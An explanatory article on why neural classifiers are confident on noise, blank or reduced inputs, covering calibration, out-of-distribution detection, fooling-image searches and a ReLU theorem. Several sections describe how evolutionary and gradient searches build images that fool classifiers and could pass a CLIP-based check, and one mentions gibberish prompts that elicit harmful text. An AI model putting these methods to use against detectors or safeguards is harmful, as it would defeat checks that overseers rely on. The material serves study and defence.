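# Why neural networks stay confident on meaningless inputs, and what that means for oversight

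## Confidence scores, meaningless inputs and missing evidence

A neural network classifier is a program that learns from labeled examples to sort inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as digits, animals or diseases. It outputs a probability for each class, and people commonly read the largest one as the network's confidence. That number can be high even when the input contains nothing to classify, as with television static or a black frame. Newer models that answer in text sometimes make a related error, describing a photograph or an X-ray that nobody attached. In both cases the output looks much like one based on evidence, which makes it hard to decide whether to rely on it.

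The simplest case is a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of small grayscale images of handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs, one for each digit from 0 to 9, and no option for "not a digit", so it must divide 100 percent among the ten digits even when the image is random noise. It could give each digit 10 percent, but in practice it usually doesn't. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a small MNIST classifier gave its top digit 91 percent on average when shown random Gaussian noise, higher than the 86 percent it averaged on real digits that it misread.

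### Logits and softmax

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, the logit. A function named softmax turns the list of logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

A classifier with three classes, cat, dog and horse, might produce logits of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the confidence is 0.67.

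Softmax probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. Logits of −8, −9 and −10 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0, so if uniformly low logits were a sign that the input resembled none of the classes, softmax would discard that sign. The exponential also magnifies gaps. Tripling the logits to 6, 3 and 0 raises the confidence from 0.67 to 0.95. An even split requires all the logits to be equal, and ordinary training on digits does nothing to make them equal on static. Hendrycks and Gimpel give the exponential's fast growth as one reason uniform outputs are rare on unfamiliar inputs.

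Models that write text also use softmax to pick each next word, but a reader normally sees only the sentences. For these models, "confidence" here means answering without any sign of doubt. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same criterion to define a mirage, an answer that describes an image the model never received. This kind of confidence has no scale, so nobody can set a cutoff on it.

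### Calibration

A confidence of 0.8 is useful if such predictions turn out right 80 times in 100. That property is calibration. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write it as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1],$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. The usual measure of failure is expected calibration error. Researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. If 60 predictions average 0.90 confidence and 48 of them are right (0.80), while 40 average 0.60 and 22 are right (0.55), the error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

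Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer network was more accurate than an older 5-layer one on the same photographs but much worse calibrated, with its average confidence well above its accuracy. Temperature scaling, a very simple fix, worked well on most of their datasets. It divides every logit by a single number, fitted on held-out data, before applying softmax.

But calibration is an average over inputs from one source, and Guo and colleagues assume that the training, validation and test data all come from that source. A network could satisfy the equation exactly on handwritten digits and still assign 0.99 confidence to a label for static, because the average doesn't include static.

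*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) applied 80 distortions (16 types at five strengths) to photographs and found that temperature scaling kept calibration error low under slight distortion but not under heavy distortion. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic changes, such as a new mammography scanner or a different tissue stain. Classifiers that started from foundation models, which are large networks with broad prior training, were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch, but improving calibration on the changed data often worsened it on familiar data.

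All of those images still had a correct label, since a mammogram from a new scanner shows the same breast. Static has no correct label, so any digit a classifier assigns to it is wrong. The only calibrated confidence would be zero, but a ten-class softmax always gives its top class at least 10 percent.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A misleading number may still be good for ranking. Researchers call inputs of the kind a model trained on in-distribution, and all others out-of-distribution, or OOD. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, start from the observation that most models assume they will only ever meet the in-distribution kind. An OOD detector drops that assumption. It computes a score $s(x)$ for each input $x$ and accepts the input if the score reaches a threshold. The simplest score is the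 maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is just the confidence again:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k p_k$$

Suppose a detector receives 100 valid and 100 invalid inputs and, to keep the arithmetic easy, gives only three different scores.

| Score | Valid inputs | Invalid inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 80 | 10 |
| 0.80 | 15 | 20 |
| 0.50 | 5 | 70 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random valid input scores above a random invalid one, with ties counting as half. Of the 10,000 possible pairs here, the valid input scores higher in 8,250 and ties in 1,450, so the AUROC is 8,975 / 10,000, or about 0.90. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. FPR95 is the share of invalid inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95 percent of valid ones. A threshold of 0.80 accepts 95 of the 100 valid inputs and 30 of the 100 invalid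 ones, so FPR95 is 30 percent.

Safety engineers tend to prefer metrics like FPR95. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) recommends writing requirements as a false positive rate at a stated true positive rate, because developers cannot test against a requirement for "a robust OOD detector".

Both figures depend on which invalid inputs were chosen. Suppose the 70 low scorers in the table are black frames and the other 30 are X-rays of the wrong patient. The detector then rejects every black frame and accepts every wrong X-ray, and its AUROC is still 0.90. The proportion of invalid inputs also matters. If only one input in 100 is invalid, then out of 10,000 inputs the same detector rejects 495 valid ones and 70 invalid ones, so about seven in eight rejections are mistakes. AUROC does not change with that proportion,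 which is why Hendrycks and Gimpel consider it less than ideal when one group is much larger than the other.

On their digit classifier, MSP reached an AUROC of 0.90 against Gaussian noise, even though the noise had averaged 91 percent confidence, because real digits mostly scored even higher. So a detector can use confidence alone to separate most noise from digits, even when the network is very confident on the noise.

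*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this success is partly luck, because MSP measures doubt about which class to choose rather than how unfamiliar the input is. A cat-dog classifier may confidently label an airplane as a cat or a dog if the airplane happens to have features that separate the two, while a valid but ambiguous picture scores low. Detectors that measure distance from the training data inside the network have a similar problem. When Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and asked such a detector to pick out dogs, it scored an AUROC of 0.537, barely above guessing. They argue that adding a "none of these" class would not remove the mismatch, because the network has to learn that class from a particular set of outside examples, and success on those does not guarantee success on others.

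### Blank, noisy, wrong and chosen inputs

Benchmark designers usually divide OOD inputs by how much they resemble the training data. For MNIST, *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) counts printed letters and small pictures of clothing as near-OOD because they look similar to the digit images. It counts textures and outdoor scenes as far-OOD. A finer division is more useful for models that answer questions about images, because an entirely normal image can still be the wrong one for the question.

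| Input | Example, for a question about one patient's chest X-ray | What a check must examine |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | A black frame | The image alone |
| Noise | Random static | The image alone |
| Unrelated real | A photograph of a cat | The image, and what kind of image belongs there |
| Same-domain wrong | A different chest X-ray | The image's content against the question |
| Chosen | An image that someone altered until the model accepted it | No fixed answer |

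Blank and noise inputs are easy for a separate program to catch. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) screens for them without reading the question, using three pixel statistics: the spread of gray values, how much that spread varies from patch to patch, and how evenly the image's energy covers coarse and fine patterns. The answering model may not check for these inputs itself, and it may treat the two kinds quite differently. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports an experiment in which four models could choose an explicit "unknown" option. Two of them chose it for 78 and 81 percent of images degraded with noise, but for only 9 and 5 percent of images degraded with black. None of the four chose it when there was no image. Good performance on noise is therefore weak evidence that a model will recognize a black or missing image.

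How easily a system can detect an unrelated real image depends on which images it is meant to receive. Software that should receive only chest X-rays can reject a photo of a cat without knowing the question. A general assistant receives photos of cats as well as X-rays, so it has to compare the image with the user's question. Miah and colleagues do this with CLIP, a network that scores how well a text and an image match. Specialized training does not by itself provide this check. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) replaced every radiograph with the same photo of a cat. The general-purpose model Gemma-4-26B declined to answer 1,599 times, while LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, kept all its correct answers.

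*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) tests each question with its valid image, a blank image, a wrong image from the same domain and an image from another domain. The same-domain wrong image has the right format, style and brightness, so the mismatch can be detected only by comparing its content with the question. People find these cases harder too. Two annotators judging model responses disagreed on 46 of 140 same-domain cases, compared with 13 of 140 blank ones. Sometimes even a careful comparison can't reveal the error. "Is there a fracture?" is a sensible question about anyone's chest X-ray, so a model that receives the wrong patient's image can give an answer that is correct for the wrong person. Catching that takes a patient identifier or some other record from outside the image.

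An input is "chosen" because of how it came about, whatever it looks like. It may look like static, as some images found in searches for fooling inputs do, or like an ordinary photograph. A detector's average error rate is a poor guide to how it handles such inputs. If it accepts one random static image in a thousand, an accidental input will rarely get past it, but a person who can try many thousands of images needs only one that works.

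### Oversight

Oversight here means a person or a program deciding whether to rely on a model's output. The overseer often sees only the output, not the input. Ahmed and colleagues give the examples of a radiology report, a field from an invoice and an action by a software agent, and they note that checking takes little effort only when the output itself shows that evidence is missing. The European Union's AI Act covers oversight by people for high-risk systems. Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stay aware of automation bias, the habit of relying too much on a machine's output. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, updated in October 2026, the Act already applies in part and takes full effect in 2028. A detector can support the overseer by sending a suspect case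 to a person or switching the system to a safe fallback, as Hodge and colleagues describe. Without such a signal, a doctor who reads "no fracture" in a report can reject it but has no way of knowing that the X-ray never loaded.

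## Experiments that search for meaningless inputs a network is sure about

Anyone who can run an image classifier can change an image a little at a time and keep the changes that raise the classifier's confidence. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. The researchers hoped to get recognizable pictures, but they got static and abstract patterns that a network labeled as robins, starfish and remote controls, often with more than 99 percent confidence.

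### Evolving images against a classifier

Nguyen and colleagues used two trained networks. LeNet, a small digit classifier, misclassified 0.94 percent of MNIST digits. AlexNet sorted photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labeled images. Its top prediction was wrong 42.6 percent of the time, which was close to the state of the art when AlexNet was new.

The main tool was an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to a set of candidates and keeps whatever scores best. This one stored the highest-scoring image found so far for each class. At each step it copied one of these images at random, altered the copy and ran it through the network. If the copy scored higher for any class than that class's stored image, it replaced that image. The algorithm needed only the network's outputs, not its weights.

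The search used two ways of describing an image. The direct encoding stored every pixel as a separate number, starting from random static, so its images stayed noisy. The indirect encoding used a compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN, a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its color. A CPPN builds pictures from functions such as sines and bell curves, so its pictures tend to have symmetry and repetition. Visitors to the website PicBreeder had already used CPPNs to breed pictures that both people and AlexNet could recognize, so the encoding could draw real objects.

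On MNIST, both encodings reached a median confidence of 99.99 percent by 200 generations, and none of the images looked like handwritten digits. ImageNet was harder. After 20,000 generations, the direct encoding reached a median of only 21.59 percent across the 1,000 classes, although 45 classes had an image that scored at least 99 percent. The CPPN encoding reached a median of 88.11 percent in 5,000 generations. For comparison, AlexNet's median confidence on real photographs was 60.3 percent, or 86.7 percent on those it classified correctly.

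The CPPN results show that training on a large dataset gives little protection against fooling images. Nguyen and colleagues had suspected that LeNet was easy to fool because MNIST is small, and the poor results with static on ImageNet fit that idea. The search did worst on dogs and cats, which have many ImageNet classes. AlexNet may have been trained on more images of them, or the softmax may have been responsible, since an image that scores high for one breed of spaniel also tends to score high for the others, and they split the probability. The experiment could not separate these explanations.

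They also tried gradient ascent, which does use the network's weights. It calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the probability of a chosen class, then adjusts all the pixels to raise that probability. Starting from the average ImageNet picture plus a little noise, it produced mostly unrecognizable images that the network classified with 99.99 percent confidence.

"Unrecognizable" is too strong for some of the CPPN images, but people can seldom pick out the one label that the network gave with near certainty. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people 48 of the images and asked them to guess which of two labels the network had assigned. People were right 74 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that much of this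 success came from a few images that do resemble their class, such as a chain-link fence, and from people ruling out implausible labels by color or shape. When people chose among four labels that all suited the image's superficial features, their agreement with the network fell to 28.5 percent, against 25 percent for guessing. For images of static evolved to fool LeNet, agreement was at chance.

### Transfer and retraining

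If an image fools one network only because of an accident in that network's weights, it should fail on another network. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with pairs of networks that had the same design and training data but different random starting weights. The other network gave the same label to 64.4 percent of the ImageNet images and 46.0 percent of the MNIST images. Both networks were at least 99 percent confident in that label for only 6.1 percent of the ImageNet images and 27.3 percent of the MNIST images. About one image in five kept its label between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs. An attacker without access to the target network could therefore expect some success with images made using another network, though usually at lower confidence.

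Averaging the scores of three networks did not stop the search either. After 4,000 generations, it had found images with an average score of at least 90 percent for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

Nguyen and colleagues tried to make MNIST networks resist fooling images by adding a class for those images and retraining. They did this repeatedly, each time evolving new images against the latest network and adding them to the extra class. By the fifteenth network, that class made up about a quarter of the training set, but newly evolved images still fooled that network with a median confidence of 99.15 percent.

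The remedy worked much better on ImageNet than on digits. The researchers trained a new network with 9,000 fooling images in a 1,001st class, and the median confidence for evolved images fell from 88.1 to 11.7 percent. They suspect that CPPN patterns are easier to tell from photographs than from digits. A further test supports this, but it also shows that the retrained network had learned to recognize the style of CPPN images, whether or not they showed anything. The network put 45 of 70 CPPN images from PicBreeder in the fooling class, although people had bred them to look like things.

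### Telling classes apart without knowing what they look like

Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation is that a classifier only has to find features that separate the classes, because it learns $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given the image. Orange on blue may be enough to distinguish a starfish from the other 999 classes. A picture with those features but no starfish then lies far inside the region the classifier labels as starfish, so it gets high confidence even though nothing like it was in the training data.

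The images offer some support for this. Evolved "baseballs" had red stitching on white, and evolved 1s tended to have vertical bars. Many images repeated one element, and deleting some of the copies usually lowered the confidence slightly. AlexNet was more confident that an image was a remote control when it had extra rows of buttons, although a classifier that relied on the remote's overall shape should have been less confident.

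A generative model also learns $p(x)$, how likely an image is in the first place, and could in principle discount its confidence when $p(x)$ is low. In 2014 such models did not scale to ImageNet, so the idea went untested there. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, built a digit classifier along these lines. They trained a separate generative model for each digit and classified a new image by how well each model could account for it. This did not remove the problem by itself, because when all ten models fit badly, a softmax can still turn small differences between them into high confidence. They therefore added a constant $\eta$ to every class:

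$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\alpha \ell_y(x)} + \eta}{\sum_c \left(e^{\alpha \ell_c(x)} + \eta\right)}$$

Here $\ell_y(x)$ measures how well the model for digit $y$ fits the image, and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor. Suppose the exponential is 0.001 for one digit and 0.0001 for each of the other nine. Without $\eta$, the top digit gets 53 percent. With $\eta = 0.01$, it gets 11 percent, close to an even split. When Schott and colleagues put the same constant into ordinary networks, it did not help with unrecognizable images, presumably because their scores need not be low on such images. They also found that an MNIST network trained with the best defense then known against small malicious changes to digits was still highly certain about unrecognizable images.

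### Rubbish-class examples

A search can show that an input exists and how much effort it took to find, but not how often such inputs occur without a search. The static that AlexNet labeled a robin came from 20,000 generations of selection, and the search could have found it even if the network were unsure about nearly all other static. Estimating how often such inputs occur requires sampling from a fixed source of inputs without selecting among them.

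Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy tested classifiers on random noise a few weeks later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They use the older term "rubbish class" for inputs that a person wouldn't put in any of the categories. They generated 10,000 images of Gaussian noise the size of MNIST images, and 1,000 the size of images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes. They counted an error whenever a classifier gave any class a probability above 50 percent.

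| Classifier | Trained on | Errors on noise | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network, softmax output | MNIST | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Same network, a separate yes-or-no output per digit | MNIST | 68% | 87.9% |
| Linear classifier, softmax output | MNIST | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| Radial basis function (RBF) network | MNIST | 0% | none |
| Deep convolutional network | CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |

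The linear classifier has no hidden layers, so depth does not cause the problem. Goodfellow and colleagues blame linearity. A linear score keeps growing as an input moves away from the training data. An RBF network responds only near particular points, so its confidence is low elsewhere, but this also makes it generalize poorly. Goodfellow and colleagues doubt that using a generative model is enough to solve the problem. One that they tested misclassified 97.5 percent of slightly altered digits, although that test did not use noise.

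They call Nguyen and colleagues' evolutionary search "overkill", perhaps needed only on ImageNet, and attribute the geometric look of the CPPN images to the encoding rather than to anything the networks require. But Nguyen and colleagues wanted an image for every class, which plain noise doesn't provide. Of the deep MNIST network's errors on noise, 45.3 percent were classified as 5s and none as 8s. On CIFAR-10, about half were classified as frogs and none as airplanes.

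Goodfellow and colleagues started with a noise sample and took a single gradient step toward a chosen class. On CIFAR-10, the network then gave that class at least 50 percent confidence in 75.3 percent of attempts. The rate ranged from 24.7 percent for airplanes to 100 percent for frogs and trucks, so a handful of tries would yield any class. One such step still fooled a network they had trained to make no errors on unmodified noise.

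The 98.35 percent figure is a measured frequency, which a search does not provide, but it applies only to one kind of noise and a few small networks. It can't be used to estimate the frequency for black frames or photographs of the wrong thing.

### Cutting words from questions

The images so far were artificial from the start. Another approach begins with a valid input and removes the evidence from it. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, did this with text, using a method they call input reduction. They define the importance of a word $x_i$ as the confidence lost when it is deleted:

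$$g(x_i \mid x) = f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x_{-i})$$

where $f(y \mid x)$ is the model's confidence in its original prediction $y$, and $x_{-i}$ is the input without that word. They delete the least important word, recompute, and go on for as long as the prediction stays the same. To find the shortest version they follow several orders of deletion at once.

The experiments covered three tasks, with one model for each. In SQuAD, the model searches a paragraph for the answer to a question. In SNLI, it decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In VQA, it answers a question about a picture. The experiments shortened only the question, or the second sentence in SNLI, and left the paragraph, first sentence or picture unchanged.

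On average, 2.27 words remained in SQuAD, 1.50 in SNLI and 2.30 in VQA. Confidence dropped slightly on the first two tasks and rose on VQA. One SQuAD question, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", shrank to the single word "did". The model still picked the right phrase from the paragraph, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Another question asked where the Broncos practiced, and the paragraph described two football teams. The word "Broncos" was removed first. Without it, no reader could have answered the question, but the model's confidence hardly changed.

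Feng and colleagues checked whether the evidence was gone by giving people 200 examples per task. Human scores fell from 80.6 to 31.7 on SQuAD and from 76.1 to 40.6 on VQA. On SNLI, scores fell from 76.4 to 27.7 when the second sentence followed from the first, but only from 55.4 to 52.7 for neutral pairs, so in some cases the shortened input had lost little that people could use. People split almost evenly when asked to choose between the shortened inputs and inputs with words deleted at random.

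The procedure favors high confidence because at every step it deletes the word whose removal matters least. An ordinary user who sends a truncated question hasn't selected the words this way. The remaining words may also be better clues than they look. When Feng and colleagues ran 150 reduced SNLI examples through a model of a different design, it gave the same answer as the original model 81.3 percent of the time, compared with a third for random guessing among the three labels. They note that SNLI's second sentences contain wording habits that let a model do well without reading the first sentence. Both models could have learned those habits from the same training data.

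Feng and colleagues reduced the problem by continuing to train the models on normal examples while also training them to spread their probabilities evenly on reduced ones. Accuracy on normal examples barely changed. The shortest SQuAD questions that kept the answer grew from 2.27 to 4.97 words on average, and people's scores on them rose from 31.7 to 51.6. On SNLI, the length rose only from 1.50 to 2.20 words. Training on randomly shortened inputs gave no such gain, so the training had to include inputs that exploited the models' own weaknesses.

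### Keeping a few pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, applied a similar method to photographs. They look for a sufficient input subset, a minimal set of pixels $S$ for which

$$f_c(x_S) \ge \tau,$$

where $f_c$ is the network's confidence in class $c$, $x_S$ is the image with every other pixel masked by a neutral value, and $\tau$ is a threshold such as 0.99. If the subset means nothing to a person, they say that the network has overinterpreted the image.

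Carter and colleagues kept the 5 percent of pixels in each CIFAR-10 image that mattered most to the network, about 51 of 1,024, unchanged and blacked out the rest. Three networks trained on whole images classified these remnants almost as accurately as the originals. ResNet18, for example, scored 94.8 percent on the remnants and 95.2 percent on full images. All three networks were slightly more confident on average on the remnants. Four people who tried to classify 100 remnants were right 19.2 percent of the time, about twice the rate of guessing.

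On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed on average only 9 percent of an image's pixels to reach 90 percent confidence, and those pixels clustered near the borders. In an image of a traffic light they were in the sky, and in one of a pizza they were mostly on the plate and the table.

Most ways of deleting 95 percent of a picture destroy what a network can use. In a control experiment, Carter and colleagues kept a random 5 percent of pixels instead, and the same CIFAR-10 networks dropped to about 10 percent accuracy, no better than guessing. The remnants that still work are largely specific to one network. Those selected with one ResNet18 did poorly on other networks, including another ResNet18 with different starting weights, which classified only 25.8 percent of them correctly.

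Carter and colleagues nevertheless argue that the remnants contain real regularities of the dataset. New networks that they trained only on remnants reached 92 to 95 percent accuracy on remnants of unseen test images. But the original network selected the pixels to preserve its own prediction, so the pattern of kept and deleted pixels may itself reveal the label, and the new networks could have learned to read that pattern. Networks trained on randomly chosen pixels, whose pattern cannot reveal the label, still reached 50 to 54 percent. Some class information therefore survives in a scatter of pixels that people find meaningless, though the 92 to 95 percent figure may overstate how much.

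Inputs that look meaningless to people can therefore still carry information. A network that recognizes an airplane from a few sky-blue pixels is using a clue that works on photographs from the same source as its training data, and its confidence may even be calibrated on those photographs. The clue fails when a photograph shows sky without an airplane.

### The searches on newer models

Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated both of Nguyen and colleagues' evolutionary searches on AlexNet and got similar confidences. They then ran the searches on two later ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network like AlexNet, but deeper. ViT-B/16 is a transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They also added their own simpler search, SPOOF, which starts from a black image, changes one color value of one random pixel, and keeps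 the change only if confidence in the target class rises. The table gives the median confidence over the 1,000 classes.

| Search | Images tried per class | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN patterns | 2,000 | 90.8% | 51.6% | 79.5% |
| CPPN patterns | 50,000 | 99.2% | 81.8% | 92.4% |
| Direct pixels | 8,000 | 25.9% | 28.7% | 95.1% |
| Direct pixels | 50,000 | 99.9% | 79.5% | 99.5% |
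| SPOOF | 50,000 | 96.9% | 98.0% | 99.6% |

Static scored low on AlexNet in 2014 mostly because the search stopped early. With about six times as many tries, the median confidence rose from 26 to nearly 100 percent. The transformer was no harder to fool than the older designs, and with static it was the easiest of the three to fool. SPOOF changed between 1 and 4 percent of pixels, so its finished images were still almost entirely black, and a full run over all 1,000 classes took less than two hours. ResNet-50's mean confidence on SPOOF's images was 79.5 percent, well below the median of 98.0, so the search did much worse on a minority of classes.

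Retraining looks less effective in this repetition than it did in 2014. Gupta and colleagues added a class of fooling images to each network, and SPOOF, now with 150,000 tries per class, still reached medians of 97 to nearly 100 percent. They conclude that such retraining gives "no meaningful resilience". But they retrained only each network's final layer, whereas Nguyen and colleagues trained a whole new network. Even this limited retraining worked in one case, where the direct-pixel search's result on ResNet-50 fell from 79.5 to 2.6 percent. Fully retraining a modern network against a search like SPOOF would be a fairer test of the 2014 result.

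CLIP, the network that Miah and colleagues use to check whether an image belongs with a question, has the same weakness. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) found single images that score high for many different captions at once, although people see nothing in them that fits. One of their search methods works without access to CLIP's weights. A person who can choose the image could search for one that passes Miah and colleagues' check.

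Most searches on language models have addressed other questions. *Talking Nonsense* (2024) used gradients to find gibberish prompts that make a model write a specific coherent text, and harmful texts were no harder to obtain than harmless ones. The gibberish works as a hidden instruction, which is different from a question that the model answers confidently without evidence. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) comes closer to input reduction. It pruned words from ordinary prompts, often leaving what looked like unstructured lists. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) removed an average of 86 percent of the characters from prompts containing worked examples without changing the content of Llama-3.3-70B's output, but the prompts may simply have been wordy. Feng and colleagues had people confirm that the shortened questions could no longer be answered. Without such a check, an unchanged output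 may be justified.

For models that answer questions about images, a search may not be necessary. *Towards a Systematic Evaluation of Hallucinations in Large-Vision Language Models* (2024) tested LLaVA-1.5 and mPLUG-OWL2 on Gaussian noise, with questions to which the right answer was "No". The models answered "No" 69 and 72 percent of the time when asked where an object was, but only 10 to 16 percent of the time when asked about visual context or hypothetical changes to the scene. The noise was the same throughout, so the wording of the question had a large effect on whether these models responded as if it were a picture of something.

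## Theory: why ReLU networks grow certain far from their training data

Those searches produced each fooling image for a particular network. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that high confidence can be reached without a search. If you multiply almost any input to an ordinary ReLU network by a larger and larger number, the network's confidence in some class approaches 100 percent. The proof is short, and its steps show which inputs and networks it leaves out.

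### One formula for each region

A ReLU network alternates two operations. The first is affine: it multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds constants. The second is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, $\max(0, t)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each hidden unit is therefore either on and passes its number along, or off and outputs zero.

Suppose a network has one input $x$ and two hidden units, $\max(0, x)$ and $\max(0, x-2)$, and outputs three times the first unit minus twice the second.

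| Input | First unit | Second unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x < 0$ | off | off | $0$ |
| $0 < x < 2$ | on | off | $3x$ |
| $x > 2$ | on | on | $3x - 2(x-2) = x + 4$ |

The output bends where a unit switches on and is a straight line everywhere else. The same thing happens with many inputs and units. For a fixed on/off pattern, ReLU just multiplies each unit by 1 or 0, which is the same as multiplying by a diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ of ones and zeros. With one hidden layer, the logits are

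$$f(x) = W_2 \Sigma (W_1 x + b_1) + b_2 = \underbrace{W_2 \Sigma W_1}_{V}\, x + \underbrace{W_2 \Sigma b_1 + b_2}_{a}.$$

Extra layers make the products longer, but the result still has the form $Vx + a$.

The inputs that share an activation pattern form a polytope, a region with flat sides that may extend to infinity. The sides are flat because each unit switches on or off where an affine formula equals zero. The region is also convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A network with $N$ hidden units has at most $2^N$ patterns, so the number of regions is finite. The network is affine on each region, which makes it a piecewise affine function. Convolutions, skip connections and pooling preserve this property, so the theorem covers many image classifiers as well as small textbook networks.

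### The theorem and its proof

In each region, the matrix $V$ has one row per class, $v_1, \dots, v_K$. Hein and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 assumes that no region has two identical rows. For almost every input $x$ there is then a class $k$ such that

$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} p_k(\alpha x) = 1.$$

As $\alpha$ grows, the points $\alpha x$ trace a straight ray away from the origin. The ray cannot leave a region and return, because the region is convex and would have to contain the stretch in between. There are finitely many regions, so the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

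In that last region a single formula applies, and the logit of class $j$ is $\alpha\, v_j \cdot x + a_j$. Let $k$ be the class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$. Its lead over any other class $j$ is

$$\alpha\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (a_k - a_j).$$

The first term is positive and grows in proportion to $\alpha$, while the second stays fixed, so every lead eventually grows without limit. In terms of these leads, the softmax probability of class $k$ is

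$$p_k = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne k} e^{-\text{lead over } j}}.$$

Every term in the sum shrinks to zero, and $p_k$ approaches 1.

If two classes had identical rows, the gap between their scores would stay constant, and they could keep sharing the probability however far the input moved. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine this in a normally trained network, and they know of no way to enforce it during training. The words "almost every" exclude the origin and directions in which two classes tie exactly. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to black images, whose pixels are all zero and stay zero when multiplied by any number. Software that first subtracts an average brightness moves black away from the origin, but black is still one fixed point near the other images, so the theorem doesn't cover it either.

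Even a classifier with one input and two classes shows the effect. Let its logits be $\max(0, x)$ and $0$. The last column shows the confidence after temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a temperature, here 10.

| $x$ | Confidence | Confidence at temperature 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.525 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.622 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.731 |
| 50 | 1.00000 | 0.993 |
| 100 | 1.00000 | 0.99995 |

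With a temperature of 10, the network reaches the same confidence ten times further out. Hein and colleagues conclude that no such adjustment of the softmax scores can solve the problem and that the architecture has to change. The example also contains the exception. When $x$ is negative, the two classes have identical rows and both logits are zero, so the confidence stays at 0.5 at any distance.

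High confidence far from the data is sometimes justified. If $x$ is a temperature in degrees above freezing and the classes are "thaw" and "frost", the classifier should be more certain at 50 than at 5. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about networks that predict numbers. A ReLU network can extrapolate correctly to any distance if the true rule is itself piecewise affine and the training data covers all its bends. But the proof that confidence rises far from the data assumes nothing about the true rule, so confidence rises in the same way whether or not the rule continues to hold.

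### The scaling test

The theorem does not give the size of $\alpha$. Hein and colleagues measured it by scaling images of uniform random noise and looking for the smallest factor, starting from 1, at which a trained network reached 99.9 percent confidence. They did this 10,000 times for each of four networks. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers, and CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes.

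| Trained on | Median factor | Above 95% confidence after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% |

Most of the scaled inputs are not valid images, because their pixel values exceed the maximum brightness. The researchers also tested the inputs after clipping every excessive value to the maximum, and nearly all of them still got more than 95 percent confidence (last column). The theorem does not imply this result, because clipping moves the input off the ray. At a factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88 percent of uniformly distributed color values to the maximum, so the CIFAR-10 network mostly received bright images with darker specks. The clipped images are valid inputs that the network is wrongly confident about, but they are an unusual kind of noise.

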